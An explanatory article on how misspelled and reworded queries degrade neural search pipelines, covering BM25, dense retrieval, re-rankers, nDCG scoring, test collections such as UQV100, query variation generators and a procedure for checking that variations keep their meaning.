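# How misspelled and reworded queries break neural search, and how to test for it

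## How search pipelines work and why one query per need is a weak test

Query robustness is the degree to which a search system keeps returning good results when people word the same request differently. An information need is what a person wants to find out, as distinct from what they type. Someone who wants to fish in Maryland may type "maryland fishing license" or "how do i get a fishing license in maryland", or may misspell one of the words. Each of these is a query variation, a different wording of the same information need. *Retrieval Consistency in the Presence of Query Variations* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2017) argues that an ideal engine would return the same ranking for every variation of a need. Its examples include "facebook" and "facebok", and "health benefits of vitamin c" and "health benefits of ascorbic acid".

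Research systems fall well short of that. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) automatically altered the queries from two standard test sets and kept the alterations that preserved the meaning. The quality of the results fell by about 20% on average. Interpreting that figure requires some knowledge of how search pipelines work, how their results are scored, and how the test sets are built. These sets normally supply a single query for each information need.

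### From a query to a ranked list

Neural search systems usually work in two steps, because the most accurate models are too slow to run on every document. A first-stage retriever picks a small set of candidates out of millions of documents, and a re-ranker then reorders those candidates. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes this pipeline as the usual way to balance efficiency against quality.

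BM25 is the standard word-matching formula for the first step. It scores a document d for a query q by adding up one quantity for each query word t:

score(q, d) = Σₜ idf(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lₐᵥ))

Here f is the number of times t occurs in d, L is the length of d, and Lₐᵥ is the average document length in the collection. The weight idf(t) is large for rare words and small for common ones. The constant k₁ (typically about 1.2) controls how soon further repetitions of a word stop counting, and b (typically about 0.75) controls how heavily the formula penalises long documents. A word that is not in a document adds nothing to its score, so if a user types "raspeberry pi" and no document contains the misspelling, BM25 can match only on "pi". Word order has no effect. When Penha and colleagues swapped two words in each query of one test set, BM25's average score stayed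 at 0.4795.

A dense retriever compares vectors instead of words. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, give the usual form. One neural network, the query encoder E_q, turns the query into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A passage encoder E_p does the same for each passage in the collection. The similarity of the two is their inner product, which one gets by multiplying the vectors position by position and summing:

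sim(q, p) = E_q(q) · E_p(p)

The retriever returns the k passages with the highest values. Since the passage vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute them all in advance and encode only the query at search time. Training pulls the vectors of matching questions and passages together, so a passage about ascorbic acid can end up close to a query about vitamin C without sharing a word with it. But the whole query has to pass through one vector. Changing a single word moves that vector, and every passage's similarity can shift with it. (Some designs, such as ColBERT, keep several vectors per text.)

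The re-ranker takes the query and one candidate document, joined into one text, and outputs a relevance score for the pair. The classic base for a re-ranker is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Joining the texts lets the model relate each query word to each document word, which a dense retriever cannot do, but the model has to run once for every candidate. This is practical for a hundred documents but too slow for all 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, a widely used collection. Penha and colleagues therefore passed only BM25's top 100 results to their re-rankers, and *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used the same arrangement five years later. On unaltered queries in the Penha experiments, BM25 alone scored 0.48, while adding a re-ranker raised the score to 0.64 with BERT and 0.70 with the T5 language model.

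This pipeline uses the query both to retrieve candidates and to re-rank them, so a change of wording can do harm at both stages. It can keep a good document out of the candidate set, which no re-ranker can fix, or it can make the re-ranker put the candidates in a worse order.

### Scoring a ranking

The scores just given are values of nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Human assessors first grade documents for relevance to the information need, say from 0 (useless) to 3 (exactly right). The measure then adds up the grades of the top ten, dividing each by a discount that grows with its position i:

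DCG@10 = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / ideal DCG@10

In an invented example, a collection holds three relevant documents for one need, with grades 3, 2 and 1. A correctly spelled query places them at ranks 1, 3 and 4, respectively. A misspelled query places the grade-2 document at rank 2 and the grade-3 document at rank 5, and misses the grade-1 document. Ranks 6 to 10 contribute nothing in either ranking.

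| Rank i | log₂(i + 1) | Grade, correct spelling | Contribution | Grade, misspelled | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.16 |
| DCG@10 | | | 4.43 | | 2.42 |

The ideal order would put the three documents at ranks 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 3.00 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 4.76. The correct spelling scores 4.43 / 4.76 = 0.93 and the misspelling 2.42 / 4.76 = 0.51. Most of the loss comes from the best document falling from first place to fifth, where it adds little more than a third as much to the total. Some software uses 2^grade − 1 instead of the grade, so scores from different programs may not be comparable.

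A document that no assessor has graded counts as 0. This is harmless in the invented example but causes problems when the queries vary.

### What a test collection leaves out

The grades come from a test collection, which consists of documents, a set of information needs (usually called topics), a query for each topic, and relevance judgements. The best-known collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. A collection can have few queries. Penha and colleagues used two test sets, one from TREC's 2019 deep learning track with 43 test queries and another, ANTIQUE, with 200. Nobody can grade millions of documents for every topic, so assessors read only a pool of documents that at least one participating system ranked near the top.

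One query per topic keeps that pool affordable. It also leaves a fixed test that later researchers can reuse at almost no cost, as *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* (2025) points out. The simplification is deliberate, because when every system gets the same words, differences in score reflect the systems, and fewer topics are needed to show that a difference is real. But the original query, the only wording in the collection, then has to represent everyone who might have had the need.

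Doubts about testing with one query per need predate the web. In 1977, Spärck Jones and Bates recommended additional queries for each request in their design for an ideal test collection, so that assessors would find relevant documents that a single wording misses. In *The Effect of Multiple Query Representations on Information Retrieval System Performance*, Belkin, Cool and colleagues (1993) had ten expert searchers write Boolean queries (words joined by AND, OR and NOT) for ten TREC topics, which gave five independent queries per topic. They sorted these into five sets, each with one query for every topic, and ran the sets through one engine over the same 231,471 documents. Average precision ranged from 24.8% for the weakest set to 34.1% for the strongest, though only the queries differed. Ten topics are too few to make the exact figures reliable. The experiment was meant to test whether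 combining the queries helps, and all five sets together reached 35.5%, slightly better than the strongest set alone.

Six years later, TREC groups studied the question together. Buckley and Walz (1999), in *The TREC-8 Query Track*, explained that the averages in a typical evaluation conceal "a tremendous variability", and that an ordinary TREC task produced too few results to explain it. The groups produced 23 sets of queries for 50 topics. The coordinators concluded that queries on the same topic were "extremely variable" while systems were "only somewhat variable". They also warned against drawing formal conclusions from the full data, because some queries contained blunders and several of the systems were versions of one another. Liggett and Buckley (2001), in *The Effect of Query Choice on Information Retrieval*, examined the results of eight systems on 21 natural-language queries per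 topic and found that the presence or absence of a word or two could make a large difference. The track returned at TREC-9, but according to NIST, the other tracks normally continued to compare systems with a single query per topic.

Bailey, Moffat and colleagues (2015) measured this more cleanly in *User Variability and IR System Evaluation*. They took topics from three TREC collections, collected queries for them from crowd workers, and ran the queries. A single system's scores ranged at least as widely across different wordings as different systems' scores did on one wording. So a benchmark with one query per topic holds constant a factor that affects scores at least as much as the choice of system.

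A 2017 study by Bailey and colleagues gives only partial support for the idea that a system which does well on the original queries will probably do well on other wordings. Across five systems, the consistency of results over many wordings correlated moderately with relevance measures that include results deep in the ranking, but only weakly with measures that focus on the top. Most users see only the top results, and nDCG@10 scores only the first ten.

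### UQV100: a hundred needs in thousands of wordings

The 2017 study used *UQV100* (Bailey, Moffat and colleagues, 2016), a collection the same researchers had built to capture how users word their queries. It takes 100 topics from the TREC web tracks of 2013 and 2014 and gives each a backstory, a few sentences that place the reader in a situation. In one, the reader dreams of a fishing holiday in Maryland, suspects that anglers need a licence and wants to know how to get one. The backstories use pronouns instead of the obvious search terms where possible, to discourage copying. Crowd workers read a backstory and typed the first query they would send to a search engine.

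After cleaning, the collection held 10,835 queries from 263 workers, about 108 for each backstory. The researchers then converted the queries to lower case, stripped stray punctuation and ran them through Bing's spelling corrector. This left an average of 57.7 different queries per backstory, ranging from 19 to 101. The fishing licence backstory had 53. The most popular, "maryland fishing license", occurred 14 times, and many that occurred only once were full questions, such as "is a fishing license needed in maryland".

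Spelling explains little of this variety, because people choose different words even when they spell correctly. There were 61.0 different queries per backstory before spelling correction, which merged only about three of them. UQV100 is poorly suited to studying typing errors because its makers removed most of them.

The figure of 57.7 also needs care because the workers were imagining a need that someone else had described, and some of them narrowed it or shifted its focus. When Penha and colleagues labelled a sample of query pairs by hand, 43% of the changes they found altered the meaning to some degree. The rest still provide many wordings for one need, and the collection method has held up well. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) still uses UQV100 as its source of human queries, and stresses that the workers saw no search results or relevant documents before they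 wrote.

UQV100 also revealed a second weakness of testing with a single query, which lies in the relevance judgements. Bailey and colleagues ran all their queries and scored the results with TREC's existing judgements. For each query they computed a residual, which is the score if every ungraded document were fully relevant minus the score if none were. A residual near 0 means the ungraded documents could barely change the score. More than half of the queries had residuals above 0.5, so the researchers advised against using the old judgements for these queries. Belkin and colleagues had the same problem in 1993, when they could not measure performance with confidence on more than half of their topics.

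The team fixed this by collecting 27,396 new judgements from 179 crowd workers, though the workers' agreement was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A single BM25 system had supplied the pool of documents, so the new judgements suited the varied queries but were markedly worse than TREC's for comparing different systems. Anyone who runs reworded queries on an ordinary test collection should first check how many of the top results have been judged, because a variation that retrieves good but unjudged pages will look like a failure.

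### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers often describe tests with altered queries as adversarial, but the word also covers attacks on a collection's documents, which are a separate threat. Zhong and colleagues planted passages in a collection so that retrievers would return them for many different queries. Karmakar and colleagues raised a document's rank by inserting or substituting one word in it. In these attacks, whoever supplies the text causes the problem, and the searcher's query is unchanged.

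In the mildest sense, an adversarial query test uses ordinary variations, the misspellings and rephrasings that users produce without meaning to cause trouble. The tester makes or collects them without reference to any particular retriever and reports the average drop in performance. Liu and colleagues class this as a problem of generalisation rather than an adversarial one, because the model receives queries unlike those it was trained on.

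A harsher test takes the same ordinary variations and reports the worst score for each need. The average loss is about 20%, but Penha and colleagues show a case in which changing "theraderm" to "thrraderm" took a BERT re-ranker's result from a perfect score to zero. A real user could easily make that typo, so the worst case is worth knowing. The worst score also depends on how many variations the tester tries, and is hard to interpret without that number, because the lowest of fifty scores will usually be lower than the lowest of five.

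Optimised queries are the third kind. A search procedure edits the query step by step, using one model's scores or gradients to find the change that misleads that model most. The model's responses shape the candidate queries, whereas in a worst-case test the candidates exist before the model runs. The result may be a string that no person would type. Such a query reveals a weakness in the model but doesn't show how often users run into it.

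Penha and colleagues study ordinary query variations, which they distinguish from "modifications optimized to trick neural models". Each of their ten query variation generators is a rule or model that turns an original query into a variation of a chosen kind. Liu and colleagues use the same term in their formal definition of the problem, and list the two data sets made with these generators beside seven from other groups. Like adversarial methods, the generators change as little of the text as possible, but they run without using the retriever under test. The 20% that Penha and colleagues report is therefore an estimate of the loss from ordinary rewording, and someone who set out to mislead the same models could cause a much larger loss.

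## Generating query variations and checking that they keep the meaning

The 20% loss that Penha and colleagues report can be attributed to rewording only if the reworded queries keep their original meaning. If the meaning changes, the system should return different documents. The value of such a test therefore depends on how the tester produces the variations and how carefully someone checks them.

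### Six kinds of change

Penha and colleagues took their categories from queries that people had written. UQV100, a collection of crowd-written queries for 100 backstories, contains about 365,000 pairs of queries that share a backstory. Three of the researchers each grouped 100 of these pairs by the change needed to turn one query into the other. They then compared their groups and merged them into five categories. They added misspelling as a sixth because the makers of UQV100 had already corrected the spelling.

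To find out how common each category is, the researchers labelled another 550 pairs. A pair could get more than one label.

| Category | What changes | Example from UQV100 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation or specialisation | The query becomes broader or narrower | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 172 (26%) |
| Aspect change | The query moves to another side of the same need | "signs of spider bite" / "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" | 111 (17%) |
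| Misspelling | A spelling error appears or disappears | "raspberry pi" / "raspeberry pi" | not counted |
| Naturality | A question turns into keywords, or the reverse | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 118 (18%) |
| Ordering | The words change places | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 37 (6%) |
| Paraphrasing | Other words replace one or more of the originals | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 215 (33%) |

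Paraphrasing is the most common category, at 33% according to the paper's counts, although the paper's text attributes that rank and percentage to naturality.

The labels are only moderately reliable. All three researchers labelled the same 25 pairs, and their agreement on those came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.42 would mean that they agreed on 71% of cases. The researchers disagreed most about naturality and paraphrasing, which often occur together. Changing "what is doctor zhivago all about" to "dr zhivago synopsis" involves both, because it reduces the question to keywords and replaces "all about" with "synopsis".

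Penha and colleagues built their test from the last four categories only, which change the words but not the meaning. They chose these because they covered most of the changes the researchers had labelled (57%). The restriction also lets a tester reuse the existing relevance judgements, since a misspelling, a string of keywords, a new word order or a good paraphrase doesn't affect which passages are relevant. One of the paper's examples of a change in meaning narrows "popular food in switzerland" to "popular food in zurich". Assessors graded passages for the Swiss query, so a system that correctly returned excellent pages about food in Zurich would score badly.

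The choice makes the test somewhat less realistic. People who had all read the same backstory also wrote queries that differ by generalisation, specialisation or aspect change. Someone worried about a spider bite might well type either of the spider queries in the table. The researchers left generators for these changes to future work.

### Ten generators

The researchers assembled ten generators for the four categories. Each generator makes one variation of a query. They kept the edits small because a small edit is less likely to change the meaning. The query "what is durable medical equipment consist of" (the grammatical error is in the original), from the 2019 TREC test set, illustrates what the generators do.

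Three rules produce misspellings. Each makes one error in a randomly chosen word that isn't a stopword (a very common word such as "what", "is" or "of"). The first swaps two neighbouring letters, so "medical" becomes "mdeical". The second replaces a letter with a random character, as in "medycal". The third imitates hurried typing by replacing a letter with a nearby key, so "consist" becomes "xonsist".

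Two generators turn questions into keywords, and none turns keywords into questions. The simpler one deletes every stopword, which leaves queries such as "durable medical equipment consist". The other uses T5, a language model that reads one text and writes another. Many TREC topics have a short title and a longer description, and T5 was trained on 1,322 such pairs to write the title from the description. In one pair, the description is "Evidence that rap music has a negative effect on young people" and the title is "Rap and Crime". The title is narrower than the description, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to shift a query's subject as well as shorten the query. The trained model sometimes dropped the words that mattered, as when it turned "If i had a bad breath what should i do" into "if i had a".

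The only generator for word order swaps two random words, which usually breaks the grammar of a full question. One swap produced "medical is durable what equipment consist of". By contrast, the UQV100 pair in the table moves "treatment" to the front and still reads like something a person would type.

The remaining four generators paraphrase. Back-translation uses a model to translate the query into German and then back into English. The researchers also tried Spanish and French, but German gave better results. Back-translation changed "durable" to "sustainable" and dropped "consist of", leaving "what is sustainable medical equipment". A second T5 model, trained on pairs of Quora questions such as "How do you start a bakery?" and "How can one start a bakery business?", returned "what is durable medical equipment", which corrects the grammar.

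The two synonym swappers each replace one word. The first uses a word embedding, which gives every word a vector so that related words lie close together, and swaps in the nearest neighbour. It changed "medical" to "medicinal", even though the embedding's makers had adjusted it to favour true synonyms. The second swaps in the first synonym from WordNet, a hand-made dictionary that groups English words by sense. It changed "durable" to "long lasting".

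### Which variations passed

The ten generators produced 2,430 variations from the 243 queries of the two test sets. The researchers automatically accepted the misspellings and word swaps, because simple rules had made them, and rejected any output identical to its original. Three of the researchers then read the remaining 1,371 pairs of original and variation. They judged whether the variation kept the original's meaning and whether the difference between the two belonged to the generator's category. A variation had to meet both criteria to be accepted.

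| Generator | Passed, TREC (of 43) | Passed, ANTIQUE (of 200) | Share of all 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of neighbouring letters | 43 | 199 | 99.6% |
| Random character | 42 | 182 | 92.2% |
| Nearby key | 42 | 197 | 98.4% |
| Stopword removal | 37 | 199 | 97.1% |
| T5, description to title | 35 | 136 | 70.4% |
| Word swap | 43 | 200 | 100% |
| Back-translation | 23 | 93 | 47.7% |
| T5, Quora questions | 26 | 105 | 53.9% |
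| Synonym from word embedding | 27 | 124 | 62.1% |
| Synonym from WordNet | 16 | 71 | 35.8% |

These counts add up to 1,840 valid variations, or 76%. (The text of the paper gives 2,040, because it puts the ANTIQUE total at 1,706 when the ten ANTIQUE counts come to 1,506.)

The high rates for misspellings and word swaps are weak evidence that the meaning was kept, since nobody read those variations to check. The misspelling rules fall short of 100% partly because they have nothing to change in a query made up entirely of stopwords, such as "how is it being you". Simple rules can also alter the meaning. R is next to T on the keyboard, so a slip can turn "cat insurance" into "car insurance", and a word swap can turn "flights from london to paris" into a search for flights from Paris to London.

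Only half of the paraphrases passed. The two synonym swappers turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy", and "what is a active margin" into "what is a active border". An active margin is the edge of a continent where tectonic plates meet, but neither generator could tell which sense of "margin" the query used. Back-translation and the Quora model sometimes returned an exact copy of the query.

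Some of the accepted variations are also doubtful. Penha and colleagues present "sustainable" as a valid substitute for "durable" in a query about medical equipment. In the United States, though, "durable medical equipment" is the insurance term for reusable items such as wheelchairs and hospital beds, while someone searching for "sustainable" equipment may be thinking of the environment. The researchers give no agreement figure for the validity check. Their kappa of 0.42 measures agreement on the taxonomy, so it doesn't show how often two readers would accept the same paraphrase.

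An invalid variation makes a sound system look fragile. If v is the share of valid variations in a test, the average loss that the tester measures is

measured loss = v × loss on valid variations + (1 − v) × loss on invalid ones

Suppose that a retriever loses 5% when the meaning stays the same and 60% when it changes. With unfiltered WordNet synonyms, where v is about 0.36, the tester would measure a loss of about 40%, eight times the true loss of 5%. A system that follows the new meaning more closely may lose more points. Unchanged copies of the query lower the measured loss and make a fragile system look steady, because they add cases with no loss.

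This supports the objection that tests like these measure changes of meaning instead of fragility. The objection would be strong if applied to the raw output of the paraphrasing generators, but Penha and colleagues calculated their 20% from valid variations only. It is also weak for misspellings, which caused the largest losses. A person who reads "mdeical equipment" knows what the writer wanted, and accidents like "car insurance" are too rare to explain a large average loss. The objection is still partly valid for paraphrases, since the estimate depends on human judgements of unknown reliability. The figures for misspellings are therefore more trustworthy than those for synonyms.

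Filtering creates a smaller problem, because the queries that still have a valid variation may be easier or harder than the rest. The WordNet generator, for example, produced valid variations for only 16 of the 43 TREC queries. To keep their results comparable, Penha and colleagues used the original query wherever a variation was invalid. They note that this understates the loss in effectiveness for the generators that failed most often.

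### Paraphrases from language models

A large language model can consider the whole query when it chooses a synonym, which makes "blackness energy" much less likely. In *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the 129 queries of TREC's 2021 and 2022 deep learning tracks in the four categories from the Penha study. Other prompts described a persona, such as a scientist or a curious child, or a group, such as non-native speakers or people who search by voice. Three rewrites per query and prompt produced about 7,000 variations.

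The researchers then paid native English speakers to compare a tenth of the variations, excluding misspellings and reorderings, with their originals. Two people judged each pair, and it counted as equivalent only if both said so. For every ten pairs, the researchers included one trap, a pair of queries that shared words but differed in meaning. One trap paired "what foods should you stay away from if you have asthma" with a question about food for fat loss. They used only the answers of people who got every trap right.

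By this standard, 76% of the paraphrases and 97% of the changes between questions and keywords kept the meaning. The four older paraphrasing generators kept it 50% of the time, but that test used different queries and judges, and included an additional question about the category. Rewrites for a type of user lost the meaning more often when that user's vocabulary was unlike the original's. Only 67% of the rewrites for children and 72% of those for experts kept it, compared with 97% for voice search. For the curious child, the model rewrote "What to do if antibiotics cause nausea" as "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?", which no longer mentions antibiotics.

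Requiring two votes caught a bad paraphrase of the query "Collins The Good to Great", which refers to a business book by Jim Collins. GPT-4 changed it to "Collins The Good to Excellent", and one of the two annotators accepted this. The annotators disagreed on about 10% of all pairs. In one case, a British annotator read "jammed finger" differently from the way Americans use it, so judgments depend on an annotator's dialect as well as their attention.

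GPT-4 did worse at the mechanical jobs. When prompted to reorder the words in a query, it kept exactly the same words in only 69% of its outputs. An automatic spelling check confirmed 80% of the misspellings. A few lines of code can do both jobs as specified, so a tester has no reason to use a language model for them.

Alaofi and colleagues also indirectly address the objection that rewriting changes a query's meaning. If the rewrites had distorted the requests, the systems should have done consistently worse on them, yet several kinds of rewrite scored higher than the originals on the 2022 queries. This is evidence against general distortion, but a minority of rewrites could still be bad without noticeably lowering the average. On the 2021 queries, the originals usually scored best. The researchers suspect a bias in that collection because it includes passages that Bing had returned for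 those original queries.

All these generators start from an existing query. A language model can also start from a description of the information need, as the crowd workers for UQV100 did. *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?* tests this with GPT-3.5. The prompt contained a UQV100 backstory, plus another backstory and its human queries as an example. Without the example, the model wrote long questions.

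GPT-3.5 reproduced at least 10.3% of the human queries word for word, and up to 18.7% when matches could differ in punctuation, word endings, stopwords and word order. It wrote about 27 to 37 different queries per backstory, compared with 57 from people, and its queries retrieved a narrower range of documents. With BM25, the top-ten results for all the human queries on a backstory contained about 191 different documents on average, compared with 94 to 105 for the GPT-3.5 queries. The gap is partly due to the smaller number of GPT-3.5 queries, but the number of different documents also grew faster with each added human query.

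The human and GPT-3.5 queries still retrieved many of the same relevant documents. Their Jaccard overlap (documents in both sets, divided by documents in either) reached 71.1% for relevant documents in the top 100 results for each query. This supports using the model to find documents for assessors to grade, but gives less support for treating its queries as a sample of what people type. The human set is also incomplete, and more workers might have written some of the queries that only GPT-3.5 produced.

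Newer models have a different weakness. Their queries reflect more knowledge than a typical searcher has. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* covers 77,004 queries that eight models, including GPT-5.4, wrote for the UQV100 backstories. In one backstory, a friend has come home from Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak and is worried about their health. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", using terms that the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

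To find such cases, the researchers flagged any term that appeared in the relevant documents but in neither the backstory nor any human query. Flagged terms occurred for 97 of the 100 topics and made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms. That figure is probably too high, since human annotators judged that only about two thirds of a sample of flagged terms required research or personal experience. A plain prompt produced at least one flagged term in 33.5% of queries. Telling the model to avoid unsupported terms lowered this to 20.7%, and telling it to write as an expert raised it to 41.5%. GPT-5.4 produced flagged terms more often than the older GPT-4.1, so a more capable model does not necessarily imitate searchers better. Generating extra queries and keeping only those without flagged terms removed 99% of the problem, but this filter needs a large set of human queries, which few testers have.

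Such queries also retrieve more documents that nobody has graded. In the same study, assessors had graded 91% of the top ten results for human queries, but only 59% for queries from the plain prompt. The models' queries scored lower than the human ones on nDCG@10 (0.161 against 0.203) but higher on bpref (0.213 against 0.169), a measure that tolerates missing grades. This reversal suggests that missing grades account for the lower nDCG@10.

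The study also summarises a 2025 comparison by Zendel and colleagues, who found that queries written by language models vary more in syntax than human ones and lead to different evaluation results. They concluded that language models are not yet a suitable replacement for human searchers in this kind of research. The evidence is more favourable for narrower uses, such as generating a few fluent paraphrases of each existing query.

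### Wordings from people

Query variations written by people don't have to be checked for realism, but they are expensive to collect and can still change the meaning of the original query. Alaofi, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation*, note that crowdsourcing is costly to scale. They also consider click graphs, which record the queries that led people to click on each page. Queries that lead to the same page may express the same need, so click graphs are a cheap source of variations. But the graphs are noisy and contain no information about the users, and two people can click on the same page for different reasons.

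A middle way is to show people an existing question and ask them to reword it. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched by a retriever. Twelve volunteers wrote two rewrites for each of 600 questions. They were also shown the correct answer, which was meant to keep them from drifting to another request but meant they knew more than a real searcher would. All twelve were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in language technology or a related field, so their habits may not be typical.

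Jang and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini produce informal, hard-to-read, declarative, imperative and ungrammatical versions, and used a program to insert spelling errors. The human rewrites were clearly shorter than the machine versions and often left out surface cues, so a test made only of machine rewrites would miss such queries. The spelling program also inserted more errors than the one-error rules of the Penha study. It turned the question "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?" into one that begins "Who is ght childer ar the directer". The two studies' results for "misspellings" therefore reflect quite different amounts of damage to the query.

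Variations written by people are more believable, but someone still has to check what they ask for, because a volunteer can change the question even with the answer in view. One original question asks which of two films "has the director born earlier", so the answer is a film. The human rewrite begins "Who was born first", so the natural answer is a person. The study counts a response as correct if it contains the expected answer, so a system that correctly named the director without mentioning the film would be marked wrong.

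Writing habits also differ from person to person, and *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds variations from each user's own past reviews. Simpler methods are more practical for most testers. Code is best for generating typing errors, and a language model with human checking is a reasonable source of paraphrases. Queries that people write from a backstory are the best evidence of how widely their wording varies.

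### What a similarity threshold can miss

Reading every pair takes time, so it is tempting to let a model do the checking. The usual method turns both queries into vectors with an embedding model such as SBERT (Sentence-BERT), which is trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The tester then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| × |v|)

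A cosine similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. The tester keeps a variation if its similarity exceeds a threshold, often around 0.7 or 0.8. The method is fast, gives the same answer every time and catches rewrites that change the subject. Jang and colleagues included such a rule in the prompt for their hard-to-read versions, requiring an SBERT similarity above 0.7. However, a language model does not calculate SBERT scores while it writes, so a tester must compute them afterwards to enforce the rule.

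A high similarity score shows that two texts are about the same subject, not that they mean the same thing. In the Jang study, the RAG system generated one search query for the birth year of the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* and another for only the director's name. Their similarity was 0.85, so a threshold of 0.7 would accept them as equivalent. Small words pose a similar risk. "Foods to eat with gout" and "foods not to eat with gout" share nearly all their words but call for opposite advice.

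Filtering variations by vector similarity can also reject good ones. A misspelling that a person reads easily may break a word into unfamiliar pieces and move the query's vector far from the original, so a strict threshold would remove the errors the tester wants to study. The problem is worst when testing a dense retriever, which also compares vectors and so shares the filter's weakness. The filter will tend to discard the queries that the retriever would have handled badly, which partly explains why the retriever looks robust on the rest.

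Word-level similarity is not a reliable check that a query has kept its meaning. The embedding-based synonym swapper always picks the nearest neighbour, but human readers rejected 38% of its output.

A language model may be a better judge, because a tester can ask it directly whether two queries call for the same answer. But agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right. In the "Curse of Knowledge" study, language models that judged where the terms in a query came from agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.79) but only weakly with people (0.21 to 0.37). The study didn't test whether models can tell if a paraphrase keeps its meaning, so the figures may not carry over, but they show why a tester should compare a model's judgments with human ones before relying on them.

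### A checking procedure

The following steps combine the safeguards that worked in these studies. For a test of a few hundred queries, two people can carry them out in a few days.

1. Write two or three sentences for each original query that describe what the searcher wants, including the kind of answer (a year, a person, a list of symptoms). If the collection has a topic description or backstory, use that. Short queries are often ambiguous, and without a description each judge will imagine a different need.

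2. Generate the variations, using code for misspellings, stopword removal and word swaps and a language model for paraphrases. Record the generator, the exact prompt, the model version and the number of edits per query. Don't run the retriever yet, because its results could influence which variations seem reasonable.

3. Reject automatically whatever needs no judgement. This includes exact copies, empty outputs, reorderings that have gained or lost a word, and "misspellings" that happen to be real words. Flag any variation in which a name, a number or a negation has changed, but let a person decide about it, since "NYC" for "New York City" is harmless.

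4. Have two people judge each remaining pair separately, with the description of the need in front of them. They answer two questions. Would the same documents satisfy both queries? Is the change of the intended kind? Mix in about one trap pair for every ten real ones, with shared words and different meanings, and leave out the answers of anyone who misses a trap. Keep only the variations that both people accept on both questions.

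5. If there are too many pairs to read, draw a separate random sample for each generator. Jang and colleagues had two people check 100 machine rewrites, and they passed 96% and 98%. With 96 passes out of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 90% and 98%, which is good enough for the whole set. Spread evenly over six kinds of variation, however, the sample would contain only about 17 of each. Even if all 17 passed, as many as one in six variations of that kind could be faulty.

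6. Use a similarity score, if at all, to decide what to read first. Run the trap pairs through the embedding model too. If they score as high as the good paraphrases, no threshold will separate the two.

7. Publish the pass rate for each generator, the judges' agreement and the rejected variations along with the accepted ones. Calculate the loss on accepted variations only, comparing each with its own original. To compare two generators, use the queries for which both produced a valid variation. Then repeat the calculation with the rejected variations included. If the loss grows sharply, changed meanings would have accounted for much of the apparent fragility.

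## Measuring how far the results move

Once a tester has a set of valid query variations, they can measure both whether the results got worse and whether they changed. Results can change without getting worse. Bailey and colleagues imagine someone who wants authoritative newspapers to read instead of fake news. One wording returns the Guardian, Die Zeit, the Financial Times and the Washington Post, and another returns the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde, the New York Times and the Globe and Mail. An assessor would grade the two lists alike, so nDCG@10 would be the same, even though the lists have no site in common. Someone who forgot their first wording and used the second to look for the same page again would not find it.

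### How much worse

Let s₀ be the average score with the original queries and s₁ the average with the variations. Three figures describe the loss:

difference = s₀ − s₁

relative drop = (s₀ − s₁) / s₀

retention ratio = s₁ / s₀ = 1 − relative drop

The scores below, from Penha and colleagues, are for the 2019 TREC queries before and after a swap of two neighbouring letters. MonoT5 is their T5-based re-ranker.

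| Pipeline | Original | Letters swapped | Difference | Relative drop | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with monoT5 | 0.6997 | 0.4950 | 0.2047 | 29.3% | 70.7% |
| BM25 alone | 0.4795 | 0.2747 | 0.2048 | 42.7% | 57.3% |

The two pipelines lose almost exactly the same number of points, but BM25 loses a much larger share of its score because it started lower. MonoT5 also scores higher on the misspelled queries than BM25 does on the correct ones. Neither the absolute nor the relative drop shows this, so testers should always report the raw scores on both correct and misspelled queries as well.

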